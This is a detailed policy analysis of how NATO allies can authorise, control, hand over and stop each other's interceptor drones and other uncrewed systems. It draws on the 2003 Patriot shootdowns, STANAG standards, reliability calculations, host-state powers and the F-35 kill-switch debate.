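Allies accepted delegation for ballistic missiles well before they accepted it for drones. NATO's missile defence combines an American radar in Türkiye, American interceptor sites in Romania and Poland, American destroyers based in Spain and contributions from other allies. Its command centre is at Ramstein. When leaders declared an interim capability at the Chicago summit in 2012, they promised that allies would keep full political control over its use.

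The allies can keep control of the decision to fire only by exercising it in advance. A missile with a range of 1,000 kilometres flies for about seven and a half minutes, ignoring air resistance and the time the rocket motor burns. Detecting the launch, working out where the missile will land and waiting for the interceptor to climb all take part of that time, which leaves too little for the 32 ambassadors on the North Atlantic Council to meet. The Council therefore approves the plan and the rules of engagement beforehand, and during an attack commanders decide only whether the incoming missile meets the conditions for firing, the exact terms of which are secret.

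This has recently gone beyond exercises. In his March 2026 testimony, Grynkewich cited the interception of ballistic missiles that Iran had launched towards Türkiye. Officials told Politico that the Iranian strikes had strengthened the case for an alliance-wide approach to air defence.

Advance authorisation is easier to defend for ballistic missiles than for drones. A ballistic missile carries no people, and its path is predictable and unlike any airliner's. A slow, low-flying drone can look like a small private aircraft on radar. A government might therefore reasonably authorise missile shots in advance but require a person to approve every shot at a drone. This approach still depends on the radar and software identifying ballistic missiles correctly, which they failed to do in 2003.

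### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its crews can let it fire automatically or require a person to approve each shot.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in May 2004, concluded that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria covered missiles from around the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The Patriot crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification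 equipment had lost power. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

The crew launched that missile themselves, so automatic firing was not the cause, but they had little besides the computer's classification to go on. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them. The Army had also trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought the crew could have prevented the shootdown by waiting, since the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. A headquarters with a full air picture might also have stopped the launch, but the battery's link to its own headquarters ran through another unit.

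On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation found that the operators had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery was in automatic mode but could not fire because its launchers were on standby. In his account, an officer at the battalion's headquarters saw what looked like an incoming missile and ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, and the battery then fired without anyone ordering it to.

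The public findings suggest that the automatic mode was set by standard practice more than by any one person. In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot units had used a largely automatic operating protocol and had taught operators to trust the software. That suited the mass missile attacks the system was designed to counter. But in Iraq, crews faced nine ballistic missile attacks among some 41,000 coalition flights, so almost everything on their screens was friendly. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

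In Scharre's account, either the battery's crew or the battalion officer could have prevented White's death, the crew by taking the system out of automatic mode and the officer by leaving the launchers on standby. The officer seems to have thought of taking the launchers off standby as preparation, but with the system in automatic mode it was in effect the decision to fire.

The same thing could happen with State A's interceptors. One officer might allow autonomous attacks in an area because no drones are flying there, and another might later send a patrol into it without checking the mode. The console should show an area's mode and its patrol assignments together, and any change that lets a drone attack without further approval should require the same authority as an attack.

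### Human decisions on the eastern flank

The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative would raise the same question on a much larger scale. It is a planned network of sensors and drones along about 3,500 kilometres of NATO's border with Russia and Belarus. According to TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* (August 2026), AI would detect and track threats and help to control the drones, while a human operator would make the final decision on whether a drone may strike. Major Ben Schiff, the US Army's product manager for the network's data system, said that "the humans are deciding what the drone does" without necessarily flying it, because no army has a million pilots.

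His statement could describe a system in which an operator approves each attack after seeing the target, or one in which an operator tells 50 drones to destroy everything that crosses a certain line in the next hour and the software picks the targets. A person has decided what the drones do in both cases, but "final say on a strike" fits the first much better. Anyone who relies on the announced limit needs to know which system the planners intend to build.

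The announcement also does not specify which human decides. The data system is meant to connect sensors, drones, satellites and the information systems of several members. A Polish sensor could find a target for a German drone while an American operates the console, and each country may have its own rule about who can approve an attack. The requirement that a human decide is also a stated policy of the initiative, which planners can change more easily than a treaty or a national law.

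If operators have 57 seconds to decide and each approval takes 15 seconds, approving every target individually in a raid of 300 drones on one stretch of border would require 100 operators. Commanders who have only 20 will be tempted to let each approval cover a group of targets. That may be a sensible choice in a war, but governments should decide in advance whether to allow it and how large a group may be.

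### Filling the gap in State A's letter

In State A's letter, SACEUR may delegate operational control to the air commander but no further. Engagement authority has to go lower, because the air commander cannot approve every attack within 57 seconds. The letter therefore needs a separate entry:

SACEUR holds engagement authority over State A's interceptors and may delegate it, through the air commander, to the operator at the console. Over land, the operator must approve each attack separately. The operator may approve an attack only if the target is identified as hostile and is outside the no-fire areas on the console map. An interceptor may launch and follow a target before approval, but without approval it will break off five seconds before its final run. Only the air commander's duty officer may permit attacks without individual approval, and only in a named area over the sea for up to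 one hour. The caveat on crewed aircraft still applies.

The one-hour limit ends an automatic mode if a tired officer forgets to turn it off. The duty officer should also have to check which drones are in the area or about to enter it before turning the mode on.

If the software links each approval to one radar track, an interceptor that turns towards the wrong aircraft over land will now break off by itself, because it has no approval for that target. If the operator approved the track because State C's radar mislabelled it, the interceptor will continue unless the operator or the duty officer aborts the attack. The system should record the approval, the track and the time so that investigators can tell which of the two errors caused a mistaken attack.

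The parties still have to draw the no-fire areas. State A knows where debris from its interceptors is likely to fall, but State B knows where the schools are and which roads are busy at five in the afternoon. It would be reasonable for State B to draw the map and for the air commander to confirm that the interceptors can still defend the power station while respecting those areas. If they can't, State B and the commander should find out before the raid, while there is still time to move the launch site.

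## Building the control link and the off switch

State A's letter now names the officers who may approve an attack, abort it or land a drone. They can use that authority only through a console that has a working radio link to the drones and credentials the drones accept. The air commander's duty officer might be authorised to land an interceptor but have no way to signal to it. Someone without authority, such as an engineer with an old password, might also be able to land it.

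### Five levels of access

NATO's main standard for controlling another country's drone is STANAG 4586. A STANAG, or standardization agreement, records that nations have agreed to implement a standard in whole or in part. According to the third edition, allies needed STANAG 4586 because countries had bought drones with their own radio links and message formats, so one country's control station usually could not fly another's aircraft.

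Under the standard, the control station sends messages in a common format, and a vehicle-specific software module translates them for one type of aircraft. If State A supplies a module for its interceptors, the air commander's existing consoles could in principle be used to fly them. Whoever writes the module has a good deal of influence, because the module determines how the aircraft responds to a standard "land" message. The company in State D probably writes the module for the interceptors.

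NATO defines five levels of interoperability, which describe what a station can do with a drone.

| Level | What the station can do | Authority its user would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive sensor data indirectly, through another system | Permission to see the data, but no degree of command |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the drone | The same |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload | Tactical command to set sensor tasks, and engagement authority if the payload is a weapon |
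| 4 | Control and monitor the drone in flight, but not its launch or recovery | Tactical control to steer it, tactical command to give it tasks |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery | Tactical control or more, and the airfield's clearance |

NATO kept the standard independent of any country's operating procedures, so the right-hand column is an interpretation. The wider degrees of command have no matching level. For example, a commander with operational command regroups units by issuing an order, which needs no link to a drone. The five levels also don't cover the powers State A keeps under full command, such as changing the code or revoking keys.

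The levels are separate permissions. A station may control a drone's camera without controlling its flight, and NATO allows control-only or monitor-only versions of Levels 3 to 5. State B's officers could therefore use a monitor-only version of Level 4 to watch the interceptors' position and status without being able to steer them. A government worried about its city could make this access a modest first request.

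The level numbers are misleading where weapons are involved. NATO counts weapons as payload, so Level 3 access might let a station point a camera on one drone and release a missile from another. An interceptor that destroys its target by colliding with it has no separate weapon to release, so anyone who can steer it can attack with it. Level 4 access to State A's drones therefore needs the safeguards that other systems place on weapon release.

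Documents also describe Level 5, the top level, differently. The third edition defines it as launch and recovery alone, but the implementation guide that GlobalSpec lists describes it as Level 4 plus launch and recovery. State A's letter should list the functions each station receives and omit the level numbers, or at least put them after the functions.

Compliance with the standard "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability" between two systems, according to the text reproduced in GlobalSpec's catalogue entry. NATO did not specify how skilled operators must be or what procedures they need. Levels 3 to 5 allow for someone outside the drone's own unit to operate it, but the allies have to write the plan for that themselves.

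### Handing over a drone in flight

Under STANAG 4586, handover means passing control of a drone, its payload or its data link from one control station to another. Crews might hand over the same drone several times in one flight, whereas transfer of authority for State A's drones happens once, on the ground and in writing. State A's launch crew could therefore recover the interceptors every evening without State A taking back operational control.

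For a drone that State A's crew has just launched, a careful handover to the air commander's console could go like this:

1. The two duty officers confirm which drone will change hands, when, and which functions the receiving station will get.
2. The receiving crew load the vehicle module, the keys and the mission file with its national caveats. They check that the drone's software version matches the letter.
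3. The receiving station joins the link in monitor-only mode. The two crews compare the drone's position, height, battery level, operating mode and lost-link plan by voice.
4. The receiving operator requests control and the launch crew release it. From then on, the drone accepts steering commands only from the receiving station.
5. The receiving operator sends a small, harmless command, such as a five-degree turn, and checks that the drone obeys.
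6. Both crews log the time. The launch crew keep monitoring for a few minutes in case they have to take the drone back.

A handover is riskiest when the launch crew releases control. If the crew does so before the other station has a working link, nobody is flying the drone, and an interceptor moving at 70 metres per second travels 350 metres in a five-second gap. If both stations keep control, the drone may receive contradictory commands. The parties could reduce both risks by letting either station send an abort during the handover and by forbidding handovers once an operator has approved an attack.

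The receiving crew should replace the drone's lost-link plan as part of the handover, a step that is easy to overlook. Suppose the old plan tells the drone to return to State A's launch crew and contact them on their frequency. If the drone lost its link after that crew had packed up, it would return to an empty field and call on a frequency that nobody was monitoring.

State B's aviation regulator may also have to approve the use of State A's drone with the air commander's console, since State A's certificate for its own drone and station might not cover that console. NATO assumed in the third edition that air safety rules would require certification when one country's station controls another's aircraft, and suggested that allies could certify likely pairs in advance.

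### Newer standards and their status

STANAG 4586 applies only to aircraft and covers only part of what allies need to share one. The August 2026 edition of the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's catalogue of NATO standards in force lists several others that matter for a shared system.

| Standard | Subject | Date in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| 4586 | Drone control stations | April 2017 |
| 4660 | A command and control radio link for uncrewed systems | November 2016 |
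| 4748 | Digital signalling under water | March 2017 |
| 4737 | Fitting weapons to drones | June 2017 |
| 4703 | Airworthiness of light drones | October 2023 |
| 4811 | How drones sense and avoid other aircraft | August 2025 |
| 4670 | Minimum training for drone operators | September 2025 |
| 4817 | Command and control of several kinds of uncrewed system | Not listed |

The radio link standard, STANAG 4660, fills a gap that NATO had acknowledged. When NATO experts wrote the third edition of STANAG 4586, allies had no agreed standard for a separate back-up command link, and STANAG 4660 was still a draft. A back-up link is very important for stopping a drone because the main link may have failed.

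STANAG 4817 is the most ambitious of these standards. *Interoperability Technology Demonstrations*, from NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE), describes it as a way to connect many kinds of uncrewed vehicles with NATO and national command systems. According to Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO's MUS jigsaw* (2025), the standard's developers first wanted high-level command systems to exchange information about maritime vehicles, and later added reports from individual vehicles and tasks for them. CMRE is the lead author of the standard's volume on maritime systems.

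In October 2025, Janes reported that the standard was in its final stages of development before prospective ratification. Its absence from the Ukrainian catalogue ten months later suggests that NATO had not issued it by then. The catalogue also omits other nearby numbers, so this evidence is not conclusive.

State A can still use STANAG 4817, as several exercises already have, but its letter should name the exact draft. Two systems built to different drafts could both nominally follow the standard but misread each other's messages. The parties should also check that their draft includes the stop commands they want, since the message that assigns a vehicle a task may not be able to cancel it.

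### Six ways to stop

An operator usually has more than one way to stop a drone. This table lists who typically holds each method when a system is lent, though an owner can arrange this differently.

| Method | What the system does | Usual holder | Danger in the air | Danger at sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | Breaks off one action and stays in use | Console operator | The hostile drone gets through | A vessel turns across another ship's path |
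| Hold | Circles or waits in one place | Console operator | The battery runs down, and an enemy can predict its position | A vessel blocks a shipping lane |
| Return | Goes to a set recovery point | Console operator, or the drone's software | It crosses a town, or friendly defences mistake it for an attacker | It takes an old route through new traffic |
| End the flight | Lands at once, opens a parachute or cuts its engine | Duty officer | It comes down on people | A vessel stops its engine and drifts |
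| Disable | Shuts down its electronics or erases its keys | Owner | Nobody can correct its path afterwards | It loses its lights and position signal |
| Ground | Stays out of use | Owner, or the host state at its own airfield | A gap in the defence | A patrol area without cover |

Disabling a drone is the clearest example of deactivation under NATO's governability principle, but it is rarely the best choice when the drone is in the air. Suppose an operator cuts the engine of an interceptor flying level at 70 metres per second, 300 metres above the ground. If it falls without gliding, it lands about 7.8 seconds later and nearly 550 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. If it has wings and glides eight metres forward for every metre it drops, it could travel 2.4 kilometres. The operator would need to know which is more likely before deciding when to cut the engine.

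*Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) includes a photograph from Latvia in October 2026 of a target built to resemble a Shahed-136 attack drone. An interceptor had hit the target, but it was still in an extended glide. If a drone can keep gliding after a collision, one that has only lost its engine can too.

A robotic boat won't fall when its engine is switched off, but a one-knot current will carry it more than five kilometres in three hours. If the owner has also disabled its lights and position signal, other ships may not see it at night. Near a shipping lane, holding position under power would usually be better than switching off.

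Underwater vehicles are harder to reach. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so commands have to travel as sound, at about 1,500 metres per second. A stop command takes 10 seconds to reach a vehicle 15 kilometres away, and the acknowledgement takes another 10, so the operator cannot tell for 20 seconds whether the vehicle has stopped.

### When the link goes silent

Every uncrewed system needs instructions for what to do if it loses contact with its operator. STANAG 4586 calls them rules of safety. The operator selects them while planning the mission, and they may include a pre-programmed recovery route. According to NATO, sets of rules differ in how much they prioritize the emergency over the mission. One set might send a drone home as soon as it loses the link, while another might let it finish its patrol first.

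This choice determines what happens when a stop command doesn't arrive, so the officers with the right to stop the drones should approve it. For State A's interceptors, the hardest case is a link that fails after an operator has approved an attack. The drone could continue because the attack was approved, although nobody could abort it, or it could treat the lost link as a withdrawal of approval and break off.

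Over the city, breaking off the attack is the safer choice. The drone would receive a short "you may continue" signal every second and would abandon its attack after, say, three seconds without one, during which it would travel 210 metres. An enemy who jammed the radio would then cause the drones to break off, whereas jamming usually prevents operators from stopping them.

Requiring a continuing signal also lets the enemy stop the interceptors by jamming it. A single jammer near the power station could turn away all 20 just as the hostile drones arrive. State A might therefore require the signal over land but let an approved attack proceed without it over the sea, where a mistake is less likely to hurt anyone. State B should know about the jamming risk before it insists on the safer setting of requiring the signal everywhere, since its own power station is the target.

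Developers of swarm software are working to make drones depend less on the control link. In the CEPA article *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such software, argue that one operator should supervise several drones that can navigate and divide tasks under jamming. They report that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024. They have a commercial interest in the argument, but the need for such drones is real. Because a drone that can finish its mission without a link could also finish the wrong one, its rules for what to do when the link is lost have to be stricter than those of a drone that needs constant steering.

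### The arithmetic for 20 drones

Suppose the official in State A orders all 20 interceptors to land, and each drone has a 0.95 probability of receiving the command. That sounds reliable. If the drones succeed or fail independently, the probability that all 20 receive it is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

There is a 64 percent chance that at least one drone keeps flying. On average, one of the 20 misses the command. To be 99 percent sure of reaching all of them, State A would need about a 99.95 percent chance of reaching each one.

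A second link helps enormously if it fails independently of the first. Each drone then misses the command only if both links fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The probability of reaching a given drone rises to 0.9975, and the probability of reaching all 20 is

0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The second calculation assumes that the links fail independently of each other and that the drones do too. Neither assumption is safe. Both links may use the same mast, power supply or encryption software, and one jammer may cover both frequencies. The company's latest update may have introduced a fault that makes every drone receive the command but not act on it, in which case extra links would not help.

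If some shared problem blocks both links to every drone 10 percent of the time, and the links behave as before the rest of the time, the probability that all 20 stop falls to 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Adding a third and a fourth link of the same kind could never raise it above 0.9.

Shared failures can also leave more drones flying. Suppose a jammer completely blocks a single shared link 5 percent of the time, and the link otherwise works perfectly. All 20 drones then stop with probability 0.95, the same figure as for two independent links. But when the jammer succeeds, all 20 keep flying, whereas when two independent links fail to stop every drone, about 98 percent of the time only one is still flying, and someone can perhaps chase it down. An assessor should therefore ask for the probability that no drone stops as well as the probability that all of them do.

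To be independent of the main link, the back-up link could use a different frequency band, an antenna on another site and a simple receiver with separate software. The lost-link rules add protection because they need no signal. Repeating the command over the same link helps against a brief loss of signal, such as when a drone passes behind a building, but not against a jammer that stays on.

### Proving who sent the command

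A drone must authenticate each command by checking that it came from an approved sender and that nobody has altered it. Otherwise, an enemy could stop the drone by sending a correctly formatted command. The sender usually attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. The command also needs a serial number or a time, so that the drone can reject a genuine "land" order that an enemy has recorded and transmitted again during a later raid.

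The third edition of STANAG 4586 refers users to separate work for encryption, so two stations could both meet the standard and still be unable to exchange a protected command. State A and the air commander need their own agreement on keys, covering who issues them, how long they last and how quickly State A can cancel a lost key.

Strict authentication can block genuine commands. If a key expires at midnight and the night shift hasn't loaded the new one, the drones will reject a genuine order to land. If they check the time by satellite navigation, an enemy who falsifies that signal may make them treat new commands as old ones. Either fault would also affect all 20 drones at once.

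It makes sense to match the check on a command to the harm that a false one could do. One operator's key might be enough for an abort, while disabling a drone in flight could require keys from two people. Each key should work only for the acts that the letter allows its holder, so the air commander's console can send "abort" and "land" but cannot erase the drones' keys. The company in State D may also be able to access the drones through its update system, and the same limits should apply there.

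### One holder or several

State A could let only one post send the stop command, which would make it clear who is responsible and leave fewer keys to lose. But the officer there might be asleep, on another call or cut off by the same jammer. Letting several posts send it raises the chance that someone can act in time, and also the chance that someone stops the drones by mistake.

Suppose that each of three officers has a 90 percent chance of being reachable in time and makes one mistaken stop per 2,000 hours on duty, and that their failures are independent. These numbers are invented.

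| Arrangement | Chance that a needed stop happens in time | Mistaken stops in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 90% | About 1 |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | About 3 |
| Any two of three together | 97.2% | Almost none |

Two officers need time to consult each other, which the table leaves out, so requiring both is less attractive than it looks there. For an interceptor that has turned towards the wrong aircraft, even 15 seconds may be too long. The best arrangement therefore depends on the method. Several people should be able to abort, because speed matters most and the drone remains usable. Fewer should be able to order all 20 drones to land, because that would leave the power station undefended. Requiring two officers makes the most sense for disabling a drone in flight.

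State A's letter already roughly follows this pattern for aborting and landing. Letting the console operator act alone to switch off a dangerous drone is a sensible exception to a two-person rule. State B, which the letter leaves out, could receive its own key for "return" or "land", limited to drones approaching the city. The console should then show who sent each command, or the air commander's staff may mistake State B's order for a fault and send the drone back up.

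### What multinational trials have tested

Portugal hosts REPMUS, a large exercise for uncrewed maritime systems. At the 2024 exercise, participants for the first time used STANAG 4817 to command and control such systems, according to Seapower (2025). They also used it to share a common picture of the area.

In June 2025, NATO set up Task Force X Baltic to try out uncrewed systems at sea. The participants used the draft standard's protocols to send data from surface and underwater vehicles into Mainsail, an AI tool used at Allied Maritime Command to look for unusual behaviour around undersea cables and pipelines. The example messages in Janes gave the vehicles' positions and the contacts they detected. This tested whether a headquarters could see what another nation's vehicles detect, which is closer to Levels 1 and 2 than to control.

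Navy Leaders' *REPMUS 2025 and Dynamic Messenger Taking Giant Strides Towards NATO Interoperability* (2025) reports that developing STANAG 4817 was a main focus of both REPMUS 2025 and the NATO exercise Dynamic Messenger. More than 200 platforms and sensors connected to a network built by CMRE, which gave Allied Maritime Command's staff a common picture and supported control of vehicles under the draft standard. Participants also connected uncrewed platforms to DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' combat system, in tests that included electronic warfare, according to Odessa Journal. This is encouraging for coalitions because Ukraine is not a NATO member.

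REPMUS 2026 ran from 31 August to 25 September, with more than 3,700 participants, 300 uncrewed systems, 60 companies and research organisations, and representatives of 36 navies. NATO (2026) describes the exercise's purpose as integrating and assessing uncrewed maritime systems. These figures show how many allies now bring such systems to the same waters, but not how often one navy stopped another's vehicle.

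NATO's newest event of this kind, Federated Unified Sensing and Effects (FUSE), took place in Latvia from 28 to 30 October 2026. It closed a two-week series of experiments at the Ādaži and Sēlija training areas. Shephard's *NATO FUSE exercise plays out real-world scenario* links FUSE to the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative. One strand tested secure networks between sensors, commanders and weapons, another tested a shared targeting picture across nations, and the last tested defences against drones. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Ādažos un Sēlijā norisinās līdz šim vērienīgākais NATO jauno tehnoloģiju eksperiments* (2026) describes the targeting strand more directly as tests for developing deep-strike capabilities.

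Lieutenant General Marcus Annibale, a senior officer at the NATO command that ran the experiments, told reporters that the strands formed "one operational chain to sense, connect, understand, decide, and act", Cazalet reports. The list doesn't mention stopping, though stopping could count as a form of acting. A team that measures only how quickly the chain leads to an attack won't learn how quickly the chain can call one off.

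The partners in AUKUS, a security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, have exchanged control of uncrewed vehicles in trials. In the first AUKUS trial of AI and autonomy, in England in April 2023, the three countries deployed a joint swarm to find and track military targets, and they exchanged AI models and retrained them during flight. A later trial in South Australia exposed robotic ground vehicles to electronic attack, making it a better test of whether a command would get through in a war.

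A country that takes control of a vehicle can then stop it as its controller. State B wants to stop a drone that somebody else is still flying, possibly against that person's wishes, so an exchange of control doesn't answer its question. The public results from AUKUS, REPMUS and FUSE do not show that a second nation has done this. Militaries may have tried it without publishing the outcome, but State B can't rely on results it hasn't seen.

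### A stop test for the interceptors

The parties can run the missing test themselves over empty sea. State A's crew would launch the drones and hand them to the air commander's console. An officer from State B would then order one to return while the console operator was sending it somewhere else. The testers would record when the officer noticed the problem, when the drone received the command, what it did and where it ended up. They should repeat the test with one link jammed, with both jammed, with an expired key and during a handover.

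A handful of successes would prove little. If the drones obey 59 stop commands in a row, the parties can be 95 percent confident that each command has at least a 0.95 chance of working. Three flights of all 20 drones, with one command to each drone per flight, are enough for that test. To support the figure of 0.9995 with the same confidence, the parties would need about 6,000 successes without a failure, or 300 such flights. Even 300 flights would be weaker evidence than this suggests, because the calculation treats every command as a separate trial, and 20 drones in the same weather with the same software are closer to one trial than to 20.

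State A is unlikely to pay for 300 flights. It could run most of the repetitions in a simulator and use real flights for conditions that a simulator represents badly, such as jamming, buildings that block the signal and tired operators. The parties should also rehearse what to do if a drone does not respond to any command, including who warns the people under its path and whether another interceptor may shoot it down.

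## Finding out who else can ground the system

The planned stop test includes only parties with a role in the operation, but others can ground State A's interceptors without sending them any command. A co-owner can call its crews home, the host state can close the runway, and the company in State D can stop supplying software. These powers come from purchase agreements, aviation law and terms of service, so a drafter who reads only the command documents will miss them.

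### Who holds what in a shared drone fleet

Fifteen countries, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Poland, bought NATO's five Phoenix drones through the Alliance Ground Surveillance programme. Their joint agency awarded the contract to the American company Northrop Grumman in May 2012. A separate force flies the drones (NATO, 2016). The buyers finished handing the system over to all allies on 31 March 2022, according to NATO's page on the force.

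The last column of this table is an interpretation of what each party could do.

| Function | Who performs it | How that party could keep a drone on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Pay running costs | All allies, through common funding agreed in 2012 | Block money for repairs or satellite links |
| Crew and maintain | Personnel from 18 national forces, as of 2020 | Recall its own people |
| Set tasks | SHAPE, in coordination with Allied Air Command | Assign no missions |
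| Certify | Italy's military airworthiness directorate | Suspend the certificate |
| Arrange support | NATO's Support and Procurement Agency, with contractors | Deliver parts late |

Italy is in an unusually strong position to ground the Phoenix. Its directorate awarded the aircraft a military type certificate, which records that a design is safe to fly. In *Alliance Ground Surveillance Force*, Major General Phillip Stewart (2020), who commanded the force at the time, called the certificate the first ever for a high-altitude uncrewed aircraft. Italy also owns the base, so it could stop flights on safety grounds without questioning SHAPE's right to set the tasks.

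Britain arranged to contribute its Sentinel surveillance aircraft, and France a drone it planned to buy, in place of part of their funding. Both were to sign a memorandum with SACEUR on how they would make the aircraft available (NATO (2014)). Britain retired the Sentinel in 2021. An ally that accepts such a contribution should ask what would replace it if the owner's budget changes.

### Germany's AWACS crews in 2011

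A co-owner can withdraw from a shared fleet without taking any aircraft. Germany abstained when the UN Security Council authorised force in Libya on 17 March 2011, then pulled its personnel out of the AWACS radar aircraft supporting the operation. Germans made up about a third of the fleet's crews.

Germany's absence strained the AWACS fleet but did not ground it, because NATO kept the aircraft flying over the Mediterranean with crews from other countries. Germany compensated by joining the AWACS flights over Afghanistan, which other allies had been crewing without it. On 25 March the German parliament approved up to 300 personnel for those flights, which freed allied personnel for Libya.

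The immediate effect of such a withdrawal depends on how a fleet mixes its nationalities. Suppose each aircraft needs a crew of 16, a third of all personnel are German, and planners draw the crews at random. The chance that a crew contains no Germans is

(2/3)¹⁶ ≈ 0.0015,

or about one in 650. On the first morning nearly every crew would be short of someone. Once planners had re-formed the crews, they could fill about two thirds as many aircraft, provided the Germans had not held most of the posts in some scarce specialism. An assessor should therefore count people by nation and by skill.

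Other allies can sometimes anticipate a withdrawal. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2008 that the government should have sought parliament's approval before Germans flew on AWACS patrols over Turkey in 2003. A fleet with German crews therefore depends on a vote in the German parliament whenever a mission might involve those crews in fighting.

A drone fleet also depends on console operators, mechanics and technicians qualified to load its software. If State A had lent all five of those technicians, it could ground all 20 interceptors by recalling them.

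In July 2026, 11 allies announced that they would jointly buy GlobalEye aircraft from the Swedish company Saab as NATO's new AWACS (NATO (2026)). Janes reports that these will replace part of the existing fleet. European and Canadian companies lead the project, with important contributions from American ones, so the new fleet's owners will also depend on suppliers in several countries. The owners could agree now on how many trained substitutes to keep for each specialism, which would be easier than finding them after a government has withdrawn its crews.

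### The Triton purchase

Denmark, Finland, Germany and Norway agreed at the Ankara summit to buy up to five MQ-4C Tritons, large maritime surveillance drones that can fly for 24 hours at more than 15 kilometres. The Tritons will join the Phoenix drones in NATO's surveillance force. *Four NATO Allies to Procure Up to Five MQ-4C Triton HALE UAVs* (Naval News, 2026) reproduces a release in which NATO called this a procurement, but Reuters (2026) reported that the four countries had signed only a letter of intent.

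Northrop Grumman, an American company, would build the aircraft, and Airbus and other European companies would provide the ground stations, data management, and command and control. *NATO Signals Intent to Expand Maritime ISR Capability* (Seapower, 2026), Northrop Grumman's own announcement, adds that the company would work closely with the US Navy. A dispute with either Northrop Grumman or a European supplier could therefore stop the flights.

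Neither announcement names a headquarters that will task the Tritons, a nation that will certify them or a formula for crewing them. "Command and control" in NATO's release refers to equipment. Since the Tritons will belong to the same force as the Phoenix, SHAPE will probably set their tasks too. But four countries are sponsoring them, NATO mentions using them in the Arctic, and a northern base would involve another host state. The sponsors may want priority in using the drones in return for their money, and they should settle that with the other allies before the first one arrives.

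### What a host state controls

State A keeps full command of its interceptors while they are in State B, but State B remains sovereign and can refuse a take-off without holding any degree of command over them. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on aviation, military aircraft need a state's permission to fly over its territory. The NATO Status of Forces Agreement of 1951 requires visiting forces to respect the host's law.

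Host countries can attach conditions to particular missions. In 2016 it emerged that Italy had agreed to let the United States fly armed drones from Sigonella to protect US forces in North Africa, but only on defensive missions that Italy approved case by case. These conditions worked much like a national caveat, although Italy was not contributing the drones.

Countries on the route can also stop an operation. NATO moved AWACS aircraft to Turkey in 2009 for flights over Afghanistan, but the flights could not start because states in between had not granted overflight. State A's interceptors avoid this problem because they stay close to the power station, but a replacement drone that has to cross two other countries to reach State B would face it.

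The host's least visible power is its control of radio spectrum. State B assigns frequencies on its territory, so it can withdraw the one that carries the control link, for example if the link interferes with an airport's equipment. Withdrawing it while a drone is in the air would cut off the operator's stop commands and leave only the drone's lost-link rules. State B should have the drones landed before it withdraws the frequency.

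Closing the runway carries a similar risk, because drones already in the air may have nowhere to land. Suppose an interceptor has enough charge to fly for 15 minutes at 70 metres per second, which is 63 kilometres. If State B closes the airfield to all traffic and the next suitable one is 90 kilometres away, the drone will come down before it gets there. A closure should therefore stop departures at once but allow landings until the last drone has landed.

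### Does the F-35 have a kill switch?

State D's company and government are further from the operation than State B is, and their powers are harder to see. Many allies have argued about such powers over the F-35, an American fighter jet that depends heavily on software. After the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine in early March 2025, European newspapers asked whether Washington could also disable the F-35s it had sold.

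Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that F-35s could be disabled remotely. Switzerland's defence ministry was firmer, saying that nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics from outside, and that Switzerland needed no consent to use them in its own defence. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* quotes both statements, and Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, referred reporters to them. The Pentagon's F-35 programme office said on 18 March, "There is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense (2025)).

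TWZ found no evidence of a dedicated off switch either. The denials from Belgium, Switzerland and the Pentagon don't settle the matter, because the two countries do not control the software and the Pentagon would have reasons to deny a switch if one existed. But nobody has pointed to a document, test or incident that suggests one does. TWZ adds that if the United States tried to ground a country's jets through the shared computer network, it would break its contracts and could endanger the rest of the F-35 fleet. On the public evidence, a remote off switch is unproven and fairly unlikely.

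The evidence of dependence is much stronger:

- *Parts and repairs.* Manufacturers seal many electronic components for export control reasons, and owners must send them to designated facilities. TWZ reports that Lockheed Martin and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney also hold key data rights, which limit the repairs a customer can do.
- *The support network.* A system called ALIS, and its successor ODIN, handles maintenance records, spare parts and mission planning for the whole fleet.
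- *Mission data.* Before a flight, crews load files that describe enemy radars and air defences. A complex in the United States prepares these files for many foreign customers, who pay all its costs but may not run independent tests outside the continental United States.

Losing any of these would weaken the jets gradually. The Aviationist's *No, You Can't Just 'Jailbreak' the F-35* (2026) compares a cut-off F-35 to a phone that no longer receives updates. The jet would still work, but it would become less useful and easier to shoot down. How quickly this happened would depend on the customer's stock of parts and how fast the enemy changed its radars.

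In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme, mainly for buying Russian S-400 air defence missiles, and blocked delivery of jets that Turkey had already paid for. The case supports the worry that the United States could cut off a partner's supply, but it is not evidence either way about a kill switch, because the jets never reached Turkey's air force.

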